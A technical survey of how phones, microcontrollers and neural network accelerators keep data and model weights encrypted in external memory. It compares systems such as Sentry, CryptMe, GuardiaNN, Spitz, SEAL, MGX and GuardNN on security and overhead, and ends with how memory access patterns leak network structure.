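A phone can keep data encrypted in DRAM even if its memory controller has no encryption engine. Software can copy a small piece of encrypted data into on-chip SRAM, decrypt it there, work on it, and encrypt it again before it leaves, so only ciphertext crosses the memory bus. But on-chip SRAM is tiny, so the software must constantly swap pieces in and out, and each swap takes time.

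Sentry, which Colp and colleagues presented in 2015, used this approach to protect ordinary phone apps, keeping their data encrypted in DRAM and computing on it in on-chip SRAM. Later systems adapted the approach to neural networks, which required a different way of moving data between the two memories.

### Encrypting apps when the phone locks

When the screen locks, Sentry encrypts only the memory of apps that the user has marked as sensitive, because encrypting everything would drain the battery. Encrypting all 2 GB of DRAM on a Nexus 4 phone took more than a minute and used over 70 joules, so doing it 410 times would have emptied the battery. Colp and colleagues assumed 150 unlocks a day, at which rate full encryption would have used more than a third of the battery daily.

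Sentry's overhead was modest when it protected a single app. The researchers tested it with a contacts app, Google Maps, Twitter and a music player. Locking the phone took 0.7 to 2 seconds longer for each protected app. After the user unlocks the phone, Sentry decrypts a page of memory (4 KB) only when the app first needs it. Resuming an app took 0.2 to 1.5 seconds longer, and a series of typical tasks then ran 0.2 to 4.3% slower. Protecting one app used about 2% of the battery per day.

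A graphics processor or other device that reads memory by DMA does not trigger this decryption on first use. Sentry therefore decrypts all the memory an app shares with such devices when the phone unlocks, which came to 15 MB for Google Maps. An NPU also fetches its data by DMA, so reading a model's weights would not trigger decryption either.

### Why the AES code must not use DRAM

Sentry's encryption is useless if the key ends up in DRAM. Sentry creates a new key at every restart and keeps it on the chip, but ordinary AES software can still leave other data in DRAM that reveals the key.

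For a 128-bit key, OpenSSL's version of AES uses 2,970 bytes of working data. Of these, 352 bytes are secret: the key, the block being processed and the key schedule. Another 2,600 bytes are lookup tables, and the remaining 18 bytes are harmless if exposed. The tables' contents are public, but the order in which the program reads them depends on the key, and researchers had already broken AES by observing that order. The tables therefore have to stay on the chip along with the secret data.

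Placing all this data on the chip is not enough, because a running program also copies its data to the stack, an area of memory that is normally in DRAM. This can happen in two ways:

- When the operating system interrupts one program to run another, it saves the contents of the processor's registers, which may hold part of the key. Sentry switches interrupts off while AES is handling secrets, for 160 microseconds on average, and clears the registers before switching them on again.
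- When one function in a program calls another, Arm processors pass the first four values in registers and any others on the stack. Colp and colleagues checked that no function in their AES code took more than four.

This version of AES, called AES On SoC, was less than 1% slower than ordinary AES on a development board with an NVIDIA Tegra 3 processor. Processors with built-in AES instructions can avoid the lookup tables, as an earlier system called TRESOR did on Intel computers.

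### Two places on the chip

The researchers stored their secrets in either the board's general on-chip SRAM or its cache. The SRAM had 256 KB, but only 192 KB was usable because the tablet crashed if anything overwrote the first 64 KB, which its firmware apparently used.

The cache was larger, at 1 MB. A cache normally writes data back to DRAM to make room for other data, which would send the plaintext over the bus. But the board's cache controller could lock part of the cache, a feature intended for embedded systems that must respond within a fixed time. Arm did not document whether locked data could still reach DRAM, so Colp and colleagues wrote a recognisable pattern into a locked part, read the DRAM behind it, and did not find the pattern there. But emptying the whole cache unlocked everything, so they changed Linux to skip the locked parts when emptying the cache.

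Locking an eighth of the cache slowed a long, demanding task on the same board by less than 1%. Access was a bigger obstacle, because firmware disabled cache locking on every phone and tablet the researchers knew of. They could use it on the development board but not on the Nexus 4. They asked chip makers to provide a small amount of on-chip memory that software could reserve for secrets and that DMA could not reach.

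### What remained after a restart

SRAM also has remanence, and Colp and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it can keep its contents longer than DRAM. To find out whether this would defeat Sentry, they filled the memory of a Tegra 3 tablet with copies of an 8-byte pattern, restarted it in three ways at room temperature, and counted the copies that survived. These are averages of five runs:

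| Type of restart | Left in DRAM | Left in on-chip SRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system restart, no loss of power | 96.4% | 100% |
| Reflash, with a brief loss of power | 97.5% | 0% |
| Two seconds without power | 0.1% | 0% |

The board's manufacturer told the researchers that the firmware overwrites on-chip memory with zeros at start-up, so the zeros in the last column do not mean that the SRAM lost its contents quickly. The researchers had no figures on how many other devices do this, and they did not generalise beyond this board.

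The first row is less reassuring because the on-chip SRAM kept all its contents through a restart that did not interrupt the power. The firmware evidently did not clear it during that restart. Such restarts matter because the most successful cold-boot attack on a phone, by Huber and colleagues in 2016, left the battery in. Colp and colleagues recommend that firmware always erase on-chip memory at start-up and that nobody be able to modify the code that does this.

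The 0.1% figure for DRAM after two seconds probably understates how much data remained. A copy of the 64-bit pattern counted as lost if even one bit was wrong, so random errors in a tenth of the bits would have left only about 0.1% of the copies intact.

### Running an app one page at a time

A locked phone still has to check for email and play music, so Sentry needs a way to run a protected app without decrypting its memory in DRAM. It uses virtual memory, the system by which a processor looks up where each page of a program's data really is. Sentry marks the encrypted pages as unavailable. When the app tries to use one, the processor stops the app and hands control to the operating system, an event called a page fault. Sentry then does the following:

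1. It copies the encrypted page from DRAM into the locked part of the cache.
2. It decrypts the page there.
3. It changes the lookup so that the app finds the copy on the chip, and lets the app continue.

When the locked cache is full, Sentry encrypts one of the pages on the chip and only then copies it back to DRAM.

Sentry worked with only two pages of on-chip memory, one for AES and one for the app, but constant page faults made the system very slow. With 256 KB of locked cache, an email program spent 2.74 times as long in the operating system's kernel as it did without Sentry. With 512 KB, a music player spent 48% longer in the kernel. The overall slowdown was smaller because programs also spend time outside the kernel, and few people notice if a phone takes longer to check for email in the background.

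*CryptMe* (Cao, Guan and colleagues, 2018) combined this method with TrustZone. Sentry keeps its decrypted pages away from an attacker who reads DRAM, but the operating system can still read them, for example when it saves a crashed program's memory to storage. CryptMe runs the protected program in the secure world and reserves the on-chip SRAM for that world, so neither the operating system nor a peripheral using DMA can read the decrypted pages. When the program needs a service such as opening a file, trusted software passes the request to Linux in the normal world. This software has about 5,800 lines of code, far fewer than a second operating system would need.

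CryptMe keeps a fixed number of decrypted pages for each program. When it needs room for another, it encrypts the oldest page and moves it to DRAM. A hardware engine on the chip does the AES calculations. Cao and colleagues built CryptMe on a development board for embedded devices such as cameras and routers, and it could run existing programs without changes. It does not encrypt a program's code, which they considered public. They also assumed that an attacker had not taken over the operating system, although TrustZone is often used to protect against that threat.

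### Why page faults suit neural networks badly

An email program running in the background may use the same few pages for some time, but a neural network uses all its weights and then starts again from the beginning. Keeping a small set of recently used pages in SRAM therefore helps it little.

For example, a layer with 1,024 inputs, 1,024 outputs and a one-byte weight for each input-output pair has 1 MiB of weights. The network applies these same weights at 32 positions in an image. The weights fill 256 pages, but the chip has room for only 48.

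If the program finishes one position before starting the next, it goes through all 256 pages for each of the 32 positions. CryptMe removes the oldest page first, so each page is gone before the program needs it again. The program therefore causes 32 × 256 = 8,192 page faults, and the chip decrypts 32 MiB to use 1 MiB of weights. If the program instead uses each page at all 32 positions before moving to the next, it causes only 256 page faults for the weights.

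The paging system cannot choose the better order, because it only responds to the program's requests. Well-written neural network software is designed to reuse data while it is in the cache, but a cache fetches 64 bytes at a time and does not have to decrypt them. Even with the better order, the program has to stop at every page fault until the page has been fetched and decrypted.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *GuardiaNN*, attribute the slowdown to inefficient use of the SRAM and the processor time that encryption and decryption take. Both are avoidable because a neural network's layers usually have known sizes and run in a known order, whatever the input. Software can therefore plan which data to bring onto the chip, and when, before the network runs.

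### How GuardiaNN plans the transfers

GuardiaNN runs the network in TrustZone's secure world and keeps its data encrypted in DRAM. It differs from page-by-page decryption in several ways.

GuardiaNN reduces the amount of data read from DRAM. Many image networks use convolutions, in which a layer slides a small filter across an image. Software often copies the patch of the image under each filter position into one large table, because processors can multiply large tables quickly. With a filter of 3 × 3 pixels, this can copy every pixel nine times. If the table is in encrypted DRAM, the chip has to encrypt and decrypt all those copies too. GuardiaNN uses direct convolutions, which read the pixels from the original image without building the table. It also manages the SRAM to reuse data there as often as possible.

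Choi and colleagues then moved encryption and decryption from the processor to separate cryptographic hardware, which prepares the next piece of the network while the processor computes with the current one.

On a small development board, the STM32MP157C-DK2, GuardiaNN ran eight networks from five application areas 15.3 times as fast on average as a version that fetched encrypted pages on demand, and was 15.2 times as energy-efficient. These figures show how poorly page-by-page decryption suits neural networks, but measuring the time and energy that encryption adds would require a comparison with an unprotected network.

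*Secure Deep Neural Network Inference on TrustZone* (2022), a summary of GuardiaNN from the European software research programme ITEA, says GuardiaNN can run on any device with TrustZone. But the conditions for reuse on the same page also require cryptographic hardware and secure SRAM, which narrows the choice of devices.

GuardiaNN also does its arithmetic on the processor's general-purpose cores. Moon and colleagues noted in 2025 that systems running a whole network inside a TEE either work only on such cores or require major changes to the closed software that controls the accelerators. On a phone, this would mean giving up the NPU's speed or getting its manufacturer to cooperate.

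### A worked example of tiling and overlap

The benefit of planning can be calculated for the 1 MiB layer above. The times below are illustrative and do not come from GuardiaNN.

Suppose the chip has 256 KiB of SRAM. Software divides the layer's weights into 16 tiles of 64 KiB, each of which produces 64 of the layer's 1,024 outputs. It sets aside three buffers of 64 KiB for the tiles, leaving 64 KiB for activations. If each activation takes one byte, the inputs for all 32 positions take 32 KiB and the outputs another 32 KiB, so they just fit. (A real system would also need a few kilobytes for keys and program data.)

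Each tile goes through three stages:

- Loading the encrypted tile from DRAM takes 0.2 ms.
- Decrypting it in its buffer takes 0.3 ms.
- Computing with it takes 0.4 ms.

If the chip finishes all three stages for one tile before starting the next, the layer takes 16 × 0.9 = 14.4 ms. But different hardware can handle each stage. While the processor computes with the first tile, the AES engine can decrypt the second, and a DMA controller can load the third. The three buffers rotate, so the fourth tile goes into the first buffer as soon as the processor has finished with it:

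| Tile | Loading (ms) | Decrypting (ms) | Computing (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.5–0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.9–1.3 |
| 3 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.8–1.1 | 1.3–1.7 |
| 4 | 0.9–1.1 | 1.1–1.4 | 1.7–2.1 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 16 | 5.7–5.9 | 5.9–6.2 | 6.5–6.9 |

After the first tile, the processor never has to wait. The first tile takes 0.9 ms and the other 15 add 0.4 ms each, for a total of 6.9 ms. With n tiles, enough buffers, and times L, D and C for loading, decrypting and computing, the total is:

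T = L + D + C + (n − 1) × max(L, D, C)

Only the slowest stage counts for every tile. The other two add time only at the beginning or end.

The same layer would give these times under other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Time for the layer |
|---|---|
| Each tile finishes before the next one starts | 14.4 ms |
| The processor decrypts and computes, and only loading overlaps | 11.4 ms |
| All three stages overlap, with two buffers | 7.6 ms |
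| All three stages overlap, with three buffers | 6.9 ms |
| No encryption, and loading and computing overlap | 6.6 ms |

The second row shows why GuardiaNN needs cryptographic hardware. A single processor core that does both jobs takes 0.7 ms per tile, however well the software plans the transfers. With separate hardware, encryption adds only 0.3 ms to the whole layer, or about 5%.

The third buffer saves 0.7 ms but takes a quarter of the SRAM. If a layer has many activations, the software may do better with two buffers and 128 KiB for activations. It could also use smaller tiles, although every transfer has a fixed overhead that the example leaves out.

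*eIQ Neutron* (2025), a paper on an NPU for small devices, explains that moving data to and from external memory can take orders of magnitude more time and energy than the arithmetic. Compilers for such devices therefore already divide layers into tiles and plan where to put them. An encrypted system can reuse much of this work by adding decryption as another stage. Wang and colleagues overlap similar stages when loading a language model in TZ-LLM, but they put the decrypted weights in DRAM.

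### When decryption is the slowest stage

If the AES engine instead takes 0.8 ms per tile and the other times stay the same, the layer takes 1.4 + 15 × 0.8 = 13.4 ms, about twice as long as without encryption. The processor is idle half the time, so doubling its speed would only reduce the total to 13.2 ms. More buffers would not help either, because the tiles would wait longer for the AES engine.

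Decryption can also become the slowest stage when computation gets faster. If the original AES engine, at 0.3 ms per tile, serves an accelerator that computes each tile in 0.05 ms, the layer takes 5.05 ms. Without encryption it would take 3.25 ms, because loading would then be the slowest stage. Encryption therefore adds 55% to the layer's running time, compared with about 5% on a slow processor.

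A good result on a small board is therefore weak evidence that the method would perform well on a phone. The AES engine in the example decrypts 64 KiB in 0.3 ms, or about 0.2 GB per second. A phone that reads weights from DRAM at 60 GB per second would need decryption about 275 times as fast to avoid being slowed by it.

### Spitz, a compiler for microcontrollers

Microcontrollers are small, cheap processors found in sensors and household devices. They generally lack the hardware for virtual memory, so they cannot use page faults to decrypt data on demand, and software has to plan every transfer.

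*Compiler-Based Memory Encryption for Machine Learning on Commodity Low-Power Devices* (Maeng and Lucia, 2024) describes Spitz, a compiler that adds encryption as it translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. The developer does not have to schedule the transfers between external memory and SRAM by hand for each network. Spitz encrypts everything the network keeps in external memory and needs only parts that many microcontrollers already have: on-chip SRAM that software can control, AES hardware and DMA.

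On real hardware, networks protected by Spitz took 1.16 to 1.73 times as long as the fastest unprotected version that Maeng and Lucia could produce. This comparison is a better measure of how much encryption slows a network than GuardiaNN's, because the baseline for Spitz leaves the data unprotected. Taking 73% longer is enough to matter for a device that runs on a small battery or has to react quickly.

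Spitz was 1.5 to 2.23 times as fast as a chip vendor's popular library, which did not encrypt data. If both comparisons used the same networks, the unprotected baseline must have been at least 1.16 × 1.5 = 1.74 times as fast as the library, so most of the gain came from better planning. A developer who uses such a library could get both encryption and more speed by switching to Spitz, but planning the transfers without encrypting would be faster still.

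### When activations do not fit

In the worked example, the activations fit into the remaining 64 KiB. If the network applied the same layer at 64 positions instead of 32, the inputs and outputs would need 64 KiB each, and half of them would have to be stored elsewhere.

The software could process the image in two halves. It would load the inputs for the first 32 positions, go through all 16 tiles of weights, and move the outputs to DRAM before starting on the second half. The chip would have to encrypt these outputs before sending them to DRAM (in counter mode, with new version numbers each time) and decrypt them when the next layer needed them. It would also load and decrypt all the weights twice, doubling the weight traffic and the energy spent on decrypting weights. With the original times, this would add little delay because computing is still the slowest stage.

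Sentry and CryptMe treat activations like any other data and encrypt each page before it leaves the chip. Spitz encrypts all external memory, so it covers activations too. Some products protect only the weights. STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU*, a guide to an accelerator in the company's microcontrollers, covers the decryption of weights inside the NPU but not the encryption of activations. Protecting only the weights may be enough for a company that wants to protect its model, but it doesn't protect the person whose voice or face the network is processing.

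Encrypting all activations protects that person only if the input is also protected. A camera typically uses DMA to write a picture into DRAM before any network processes it. Unless the camera's data goes straight to on-chip memory or is encrypted before it reaches DRAM, an attacker who reads the DRAM can copy the picture.

### Which designs detect altered data

Sentry does not check whether someone has changed the data in DRAM. Colp and colleagues excluded such attacks over the memory bus because of their estimated cost, ten years before researchers used cheap interposers on servers. CryptMe's threat model also covers attackers who read memory but not those who alter it. This omission matters more for CryptMe because it leaves program code unencrypted in DRAM, and altered code could leak the data that the program decrypts.

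GuardiaNN's abstract describes encryption and isolation but no integrity checks. Maeng and Lucia name data manipulation as a threat, but the only protection their abstract claims for Spitz is encryption, which would not detect manipulation.

*TrustZone as a Secure Tensor Processor*, a research poster, includes integrity checks in its design. The design brings tiles into less than 2 MB of secure memory, decrypts them, and uses HMAC, a common message authentication code, to detect changes. It also records the steps of the calculation in a chain of checksums. If the device can reach a trusted cloud server, the server can verify the chain afterwards, which can reveal that the device skipped or replaced part of the network.

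Checking integrity tile by tile takes little extra storage. In the worked example, one 8-byte MAC per tile would add 128 bytes to a 1 MiB layer. If a separate circuit can check each tile in less than 0.4 ms, it adds a delay only for the first tile. If the AES engine must also check the tiles and needs 0.6 ms per tile for both jobs, the layer takes 10.2 ms instead of 6.9 ms.

A MAC that covers a whole tile is less convenient for activations that leave the chip, because the next layer may need them in different groups. Each weight tile in the example produces 2 KiB of outputs, 64 for each of the 32 positions. Suppose each 2 KiB group has its own MAC and the next layer needs all 1,024 values for one position. Those values are spread over 16 groups, so the chip has to read 32 KiB to check the 1 KiB it needs. Smaller groups would avoid this but require more MACs. Because encryption and integrity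 checks slow an accelerator mainly by adding memory traffic, Tong, Lee and colleagues developed a way to model this choice in 2025.

For weights, a MAC that also covers the tile's position in the model is nearly enough, since each tile has only one correct version until the developer updates the model. Activations change with every run, so they also need protection against replay. According to Xuan and colleagues, secure accelerators typically combine counter-mode encryption with a MAC for each block, and often add an integrity tree.

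## Neural accelerators that encrypt everything they write to external memory

GuardiaNN and Spitz use AES hardware that suits a small processor but could not decrypt weights fast enough for a phone's NPU. An accelerator can instead have its own encryption engine on the path to DRAM that encrypts everything the accelerator writes and decrypts everything it reads. Most research on these accelerators is about keeping the engine from slowing them down.

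### Why an ordinary engine slows an accelerator

The simplest approach is to give the accelerator the kind of encryption engine Intel built for the original SGX, which uses an integrity tree along with a version number and a MAC for every 64 bytes. Hua and colleagues simulated this design in 2022 on two accelerators, one modelled on Google's first TPU, a server chip for neural networks, and the other on a Samsung NPU. On average, the six networks they tested took 24% longer to run than without protection.

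The delay came from extra memory traffic, which averaged 36% and reached 55% for a recommendation model that looks up scattered entries in large tables. Version numbers and the tree that protects them can cause far more of this traffic than the MACs. A cache for recently used version numbers helps an accelerator little. The 32 KB cache in the simulation could cover at most about 256 KB of data, but an accelerator reads many megabytes of weights before it returns to the first ones, and by then the cache has replaced their version numbers.

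The AES hardware can also be too slow to keep up with the memory. Zuo, Hua and colleagues, in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators*, simulated an older NVIDIA graphics processor with an AES engine in each of its six memory controllers. The memory could deliver more than 160 GB per second, but the six engines could process only 48 GB per second. With everything encrypted, three image networks took 39 to 60% longer to run. Counter mode did not solve the problem, because it hides the delay of each AES calculation but does not increase the engines' throughput, and the counters added memory traffic.

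Researchers disagree about whether adding more encryption engines to a chip is practical. Zuo and colleagues call it "ruinously costly", because one engine usually takes up more than 1 mm² and memory controllers get less than a tenth of the chip. *GuardNN* estimates a much smaller overhead. It calculates that 344 very small AES circuits would match the 34 GB per second memory bandwidth of Google's first TPU while adding 0.3% to its area and 1.8% to its power consumption. Together, these circuits would cover about 1.1 mm², the same area as one 6.6 GB-per-second engine in the comparison by Zuo and colleagues. Part of the difference is due to the newer manufacturing process used for the small circuits.

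A phone that reads weights at 60 GB per second would need about 480 of the small circuits at their rated speed. Together they would take up only 1.5 mm² but use about 1.9 watts, which is a lot for a phone, so power seems a bigger obstacle than chip area. Today's manufacturing processes should reduce the power use considerably.

### Leaving some weights unencrypted

SEAL, the design Zuo and colleagues proposed, needs less AES capacity because it encrypts only half the weights in most layers. Each layer receives grids of values called input channels. SEAL divides the layer's weights into rows, one for each input channel, adds up the absolute values in each row, and encrypts the rows with the largest sums.

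SEAL also encrypts the activations that these rows multiply, because an attacker who could read all of a layer's inputs and outputs could calculate its weights. For the same reason, it fully encrypts the first and last few layers of the network, where an attacker may know the inputs or outputs.

The argument for leaving the other rows readable comes from pruning, which shrinks a network by removing its small weights. A pruned network can regain its original accuracy after some retraining, which suggests that the small weights contribute little to the network's value.

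Zuo and colleagues tested this on three image networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their simulated attacker knew the architecture and had 5,000 images, generated 40,000 more, and used the protected device's answers to train a copy:

| Weights the attacker could read | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| All | 94% |
| The smallest 80% | 80% |
| The smallest 60% or fewer | about 75% |
| None | 75% |

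Preventing adversarial examples took slightly more encryption. When the attacker could read no weights, about 20% of the examples prepared on the copy also fooled the original. SEAL had to encrypt half the weights to keep the rate that low, so the researchers chose that setting. In their simulation, the processor then ran 1.34 to 1.4 times as fast as with full encryption.

These tests do not show that the readable weights are harmless. Some copies made with half the weights produced adversarial examples that worked less often than those from copies made with none. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so having it should never make an attack worse. The simulated attacker evidently did not make the best use of the weights, and a better attacker might learn more from them.

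SEAL also offers the phone's user little protection, because many activations remain readable. Zuo and colleagues assumed in their 2020 preprint that an attacker usually knows the network's inputs and outputs, and gave a self-driving car as an example. That assumption is reasonable for pictures of a public road but not for a private conversation. Designers have no reason to take these risks if a chip has enough AES capacity to encrypt everything.

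### Calculating version numbers instead of storing them

Before a network runs, a compiler normally fixes the order in which the accelerator will read and write each tile, so the chip can compute each version number as needed.

In MGX, the design by Hua and colleagues, every write to an address must use a higher version number than the previous write there, and every read must use the number from the latest write. Reading data does not change its version number, no matter how often or in what order the accelerator reads it.

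For example, suppose a layer has two tiles of inputs (X), four tiles of weights (W) and two tiles of outputs (Y):

Y₁ = X₁W₁ + X₂W₃

Y₂ = X₁W₂ + X₂W₄

In this schedule, the accelerator calculates the first half of each sum, stores the partial results in DRAM, and adds the second half later. If the weights have version number 1 and the previous layer wrote the inputs with version number 7, the layer runs like this:

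| Step | Reads from DRAM (version number) | Writes to DRAM (version number) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X₁ (7), W₁ (1) | Partial Y₁ (8) |
| 2 | X₁ (7), W₂ (1) | Partial Y₂ (8) |
| 3 | X₂ (7), W₃ (1), partial Y₁ (8) | Final Y₁ (9) |
| 4 | X₂ (7), W₄ (1), partial Y₂ (8) | Final Y₂ (9) |

The next layer reads Y with version 9 and writes its own outputs with version numbers 10 and above. When the network receives a new input, the version numbers for activations keep rising. The weights keep version number 1 until the developer updates the model.

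Y₁ and Y₂ can share a version number because the engine also uses the address to make each pad. Two bits of the version number indicate whether the data is a weight or an activation. This prevents the engine from reusing a pad when activations occupy memory that once held weights.

MGX prevents replay without an integrity tree. Suppose an attacker records the partial Y₁ and its MAC after step 1 and puts them back after step 3. When the chip reads Y₁ for the next layer, it checks the MAC using version number 9, but the old MAC was calculated with 8, so the check fails. The attacker cannot change the version number used in the check, because the chip calculates it itself.

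Some networks reuse a layer's outputs several layers later, so the simplest version of MGX stores one number per layer and one for all the weights. For a network with 127 layers, these numbers take up 1 KB on the chip and no DRAM.

MGX also works with networks that skip some calculations depending on the input, because skipping a version number does no harm. Hua and colleagues confirmed this by emulating several such networks in software.

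The main disadvantage is that security now depends on software. SGX's hardware raised the version number at every write, whatever the software did. In MGX, a program on the accelerator's control processor chooses the version numbers, and a bug that repeated one could make the engine reuse a pad. Hua and colleagues therefore include this program in attestation, so users can check which version of it is running.

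The method should suit language models, although the only one in the tests of MGX was BERT, which analyses text but does not write it. If a model that writes text stores each entry in its KV cache only once, all the entries in a conversation can share a version number. But if the user changes an earlier message, new entries may overwrite old ones and would then need a higher version number.

*TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) removes the integrity tree. It is designed for the NPUs in systems-on-chip, which increasingly handle critical tasks such as autonomous driving. According to Xuan and colleagues, TNPU generates its version numbers in on-chip caches.

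Accelerators that don't store version numbers still need MACs in DRAM. MGX usually uses one MAC for every 512 bytes, but it uses one for every 64 bytes in the recommendation model's tables because the model reads them in small, scattered parts.

In simulations by Hua and colleagues, calculating the version numbers reduced the average slowdown from 24% to 8%. Larger MAC blocks alone reduced it to 16%, and the two changes together reduced it to 3.2%. Most of the benefit came from no longer storing the version numbers and their tree.

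### When the main processor is not trustworthy

Software on the main processor usually tells an accelerator what to do, and on a phone an attacker may control that software. GuardNN, by the same four researchers as MGX, protects secrets even then, because its accelerator has no instruction that outputs them unencrypted. Malicious software can make the accelerator perform the wrong calculations, but it still encrypts the results before they leave the chip.

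In GuardNN, the accelerator sets the version numbers for writes by counting them itself, so outside software cannot make it reuse a pad. The main processor supplies the version numbers for reading activations, so the accelerator does not have to track them. If one of these numbers is wrong, the data decrypts to nonsense and is not revealed.

*GuardNN* describes a prototype built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The prototype encrypts data but does not check its integrity. For four image networks and eight configurations, *GuardNN* reports that it ran 0.2 to 3.1% slower than the same accelerator without encryption. The prototype had three AES engines, and a fourth would have reduced the largest slowdown to 1.9%.

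Encryption added a lot of hardware to the prototype. In one configuration, each AES engine increased the number of basic logic blocks in the accelerator by 8.2%, so three engines added about a quarter. A purpose-built chip should need proportionally less, but the 0.3% figure for Google's TPU is only a calculated estimate. The prototype ran on an FPGA at 200 MHz, so the experiment does not show that the engines could keep up with a phone's NPU.

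The results for GuardNN with integrity checks come only from simulation. The paper's text gives an average inference slowdown of 1.05%, but this is probably a misprint for 1.05 times the original running time, a 5% slowdown. The comparison table lists the overhead as a factor of 1.05, and the text elsewhere gives 5% for one of the networks.

GuardNN would need changes before it could protect a company's model on a customer's phone. It is designed for a remote user who owns both the model and the inputs, and it encrypts the outputs for that user. A phone app has to show its outputs to the customer, but the company wants to hide the weights from that customer. GuardNN could therefore no longer guarantee that nothing leaves the accelerator unencrypted, so its designers would have to decide which outputs the customer may see.

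### One MAC for a whole layer

Even with 512-byte blocks, an accelerator has to fetch a MAC for each block. Shrivastava's *Seculator* (2022) proposed a design, later called Securator, that exploits the regular way networks use memory. As Xuan and colleagues describe it, Securator calculates a MAC for every 32-byte block but XORs all the MACs in a layer into one. The chip repeats the calculation as it reads the layer and compares the two results at the end.

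XOR gives the same result in any order, so if each MAC depends only on the encrypted data, an attacker could swap two tiles in DRAM without changing the layer's MAC. *SeDA*, by Xuan, Wang and colleagues, prevents this by including each block's address, version number, layer and position in its MAC. A block that has moved then produces a different MAC.

Overlapping tiles can also make the chip report tampering where there was none. In a convolution, neighbouring tiles often share some rows of pixels, and the chip reads those rows twice. If it also includes their MACs twice, they cancel out, because any value XORed with itself is zero, and the total no longer matches. The same problem can occur when one layer writes its outputs in tiles of one shape and the next layer reads them in tiles of another.

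In their February 2026 paper, Xuan and colleagues solve this by choosing blocks that fit evenly into both the overlap and the rest of the tile. The block length is the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides all the lengths involved. For example, if each tile has 10 rows and shares 2 with the next, the lengths are 8 and 2, and their greatest common divisor is 2. With blocks of 2 rows, each tile contains five blocks and the overlap is one block, which the chip can count once.

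A message authentication code (MAC) for a whole layer is small enough to keep in on-chip SRAM. The chip can also use a single MAC for all the weights in the model. But it cannot finish checking a layer until it has read all of it, and by then it has already computed with the data. With one MAC for the model, the check finishes only at the end of inference, so the chip should hold back the network's output until the check succeeds. Giving smaller blocks their own MACs would let the chip detect tampering earlier but would increase memory traffic.

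### One AES engine for several pads

The 2026 design by Xuan and colleagues also uses fewer AES engines than Securator. It runs AES only once per 64-byte block, while Securator uses four engines to make the block's four pads at once.

They cannot use the same pad for all four pieces, because encrypting an all-zero piece would write the pad itself to DRAM, and an attacker who recognised it could decrypt the rest of the block.

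The researchers instead make a different pad for each piece from one AES result. AES with a 128-bit key works in ten rounds and calculates a separate round key for each. Combining the result with different selections of these ten keys gives up to 1,024 pads. In a simulation based on published AES circuits, area and power consumption hardly grew as the required bandwidth increased, whereas with several ordinary engines both grew in proportion to it.

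This method would be attractive for a phone, where the power consumption of AES could be a serious problem, but its security argument is less convincing than the one for ordinary counter mode. Xuan and colleagues argue that each pad looks random because AES output looks random and XORing it with an unknown value does not change that. This argument considers each pad separately, but the pads in a block all come from the same AES result and are therefore related. The usual security proofs for AES do not cover combining its output with its own round keys. A manufacturer should not adopt the method without a thorough independent analysis.

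The rest of the design does not depend on this shortcut, so an accelerator could use ordinary AES engines and still check integrity with one MAC per layer.

### What the reported costs are worth

The slowdowns below are for inference, compared with an accelerator that has no protection:

| Design | Version numbers | Integrity check | Slowdown | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-style engine | Stored in DRAM | One MAC per 64 bytes, with a tree | 24% | Simulation |
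| SEAL (2020 preprint) | Stored beside the data | None | 5–7% | Simulation |
| GuardNN, encryption only | Counted on the chip for writes | None | 0.2–3.1% | FPGA |
| GuardNN with integrity checks | Counted on the chip for writes | One MAC per large block | About 5% | Simulation |
| MGX | Calculated on the chip | Usually one MAC per 512 bytes | 3.2% | Simulation |
| SeDA and the 2026 design | Calculated on the chip | One MAC per layer or model | Under 1% | Simulation |

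Small differences between these figures mean little because the researchers used different accelerators and networks. Xuan and colleagues provide some outside support for the MGX result. They simulated MGX with 512-byte blocks to compare it with their own design, and found slowdowns of 2.9% on a phone accelerator and 4.3% on a server accelerator. They had no reason to favor MGX, but both teams used versions of the same simulator, so its errors may affect both results.

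The papers on SeDA and the 2026 design come largely from the same team and report the same simulated slowdowns and memory traffic, so their results do not support each other in the same way. Both also claim an improvement of about 12%, but a phone accelerator using MGX with 512-byte blocks is only 2.9% slower than an unprotected one, so switching from MGX to either design would save less than 3% of the running time.

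The energy savings may matter more, because phones run on batteries. In the simulation of the phone accelerator, MGX with 512-byte blocks increased the energy used for memory access by 9.9%, while the new design increased it by less than 1.6%. However, memory access is only part of a phone's total energy use.

The simulated phone accelerator had a memory bandwidth of 10 GB per second, about a sixth of the 60 GB per second in the earlier Llama example. A faster memory bus needs more AES capacity, so these results don't show whether a current phone could encrypt all its traffic without slowing down. Most of the test networks were also image classifiers and other older types rather than language models that write text, which would slow down almost in proportion to any extra memory traffic or shortage of AES capacity.

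Fewer of these accelerators have been built as working chips than have been simulated. In 2024, researchers at MIT presented a small machine-learning chip designed to resist bus probing and power measurements. It keeps the model encrypted in external memory and decrypts it on the chip, using a key derived from tiny manufacturing differences unique to each chip. The security features made the chip larger and less energy-efficient.

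## What still leaks: access patterns and the on-chip memory itself

Designs that keep a model encrypted in DRAM assume that an observer can learn nothing useful from the ciphertext and that nobody can read the on-chip memory that holds the plaintext and the keys. Researchers have found exceptions to both assumptions.

### What addresses reveal about a network

Encryption hides the data on the bus but not the addresses, the amount of data or the timing. These are easy to interpret for a neural network because each layer writes its outputs to DRAM and the next layer reads them back. The order of writes and reads therefore shows where one layer ends and the next begins, and the amount of data narrows down the possible size of each layer. If an accelerator does the same work regardless of the weights and the input, this pattern can reveal the network's structure but not its weights or input.

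In 2018, before they designed MGX, Hua and colleagues studied how much of a neural network's structure an observer could infer from an accelerator with encrypted memory. For AlexNet, an older image classifier, they narrowed the possibilities to 24 structures. Several candidates remained because different layers can move the same amount of data. For example, AlexNet's third convolution applies 3 × 3 filters to 256 channels of 13 × 13 values. Applying 6 × 6 filters to 64 channels of 26 × 26 values would need as many weights and inputs.

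After training, the 24 candidates ranged in accuracy from 46.5% to 58.8%, and three beat the original structure's 57.3%. A thief with suitable training data therefore doesn't need to know which candidate is the real one. For SqueezeNet, a more recent and complicated network, nine candidates remained, assuming that its repeated modules all had the same structure.

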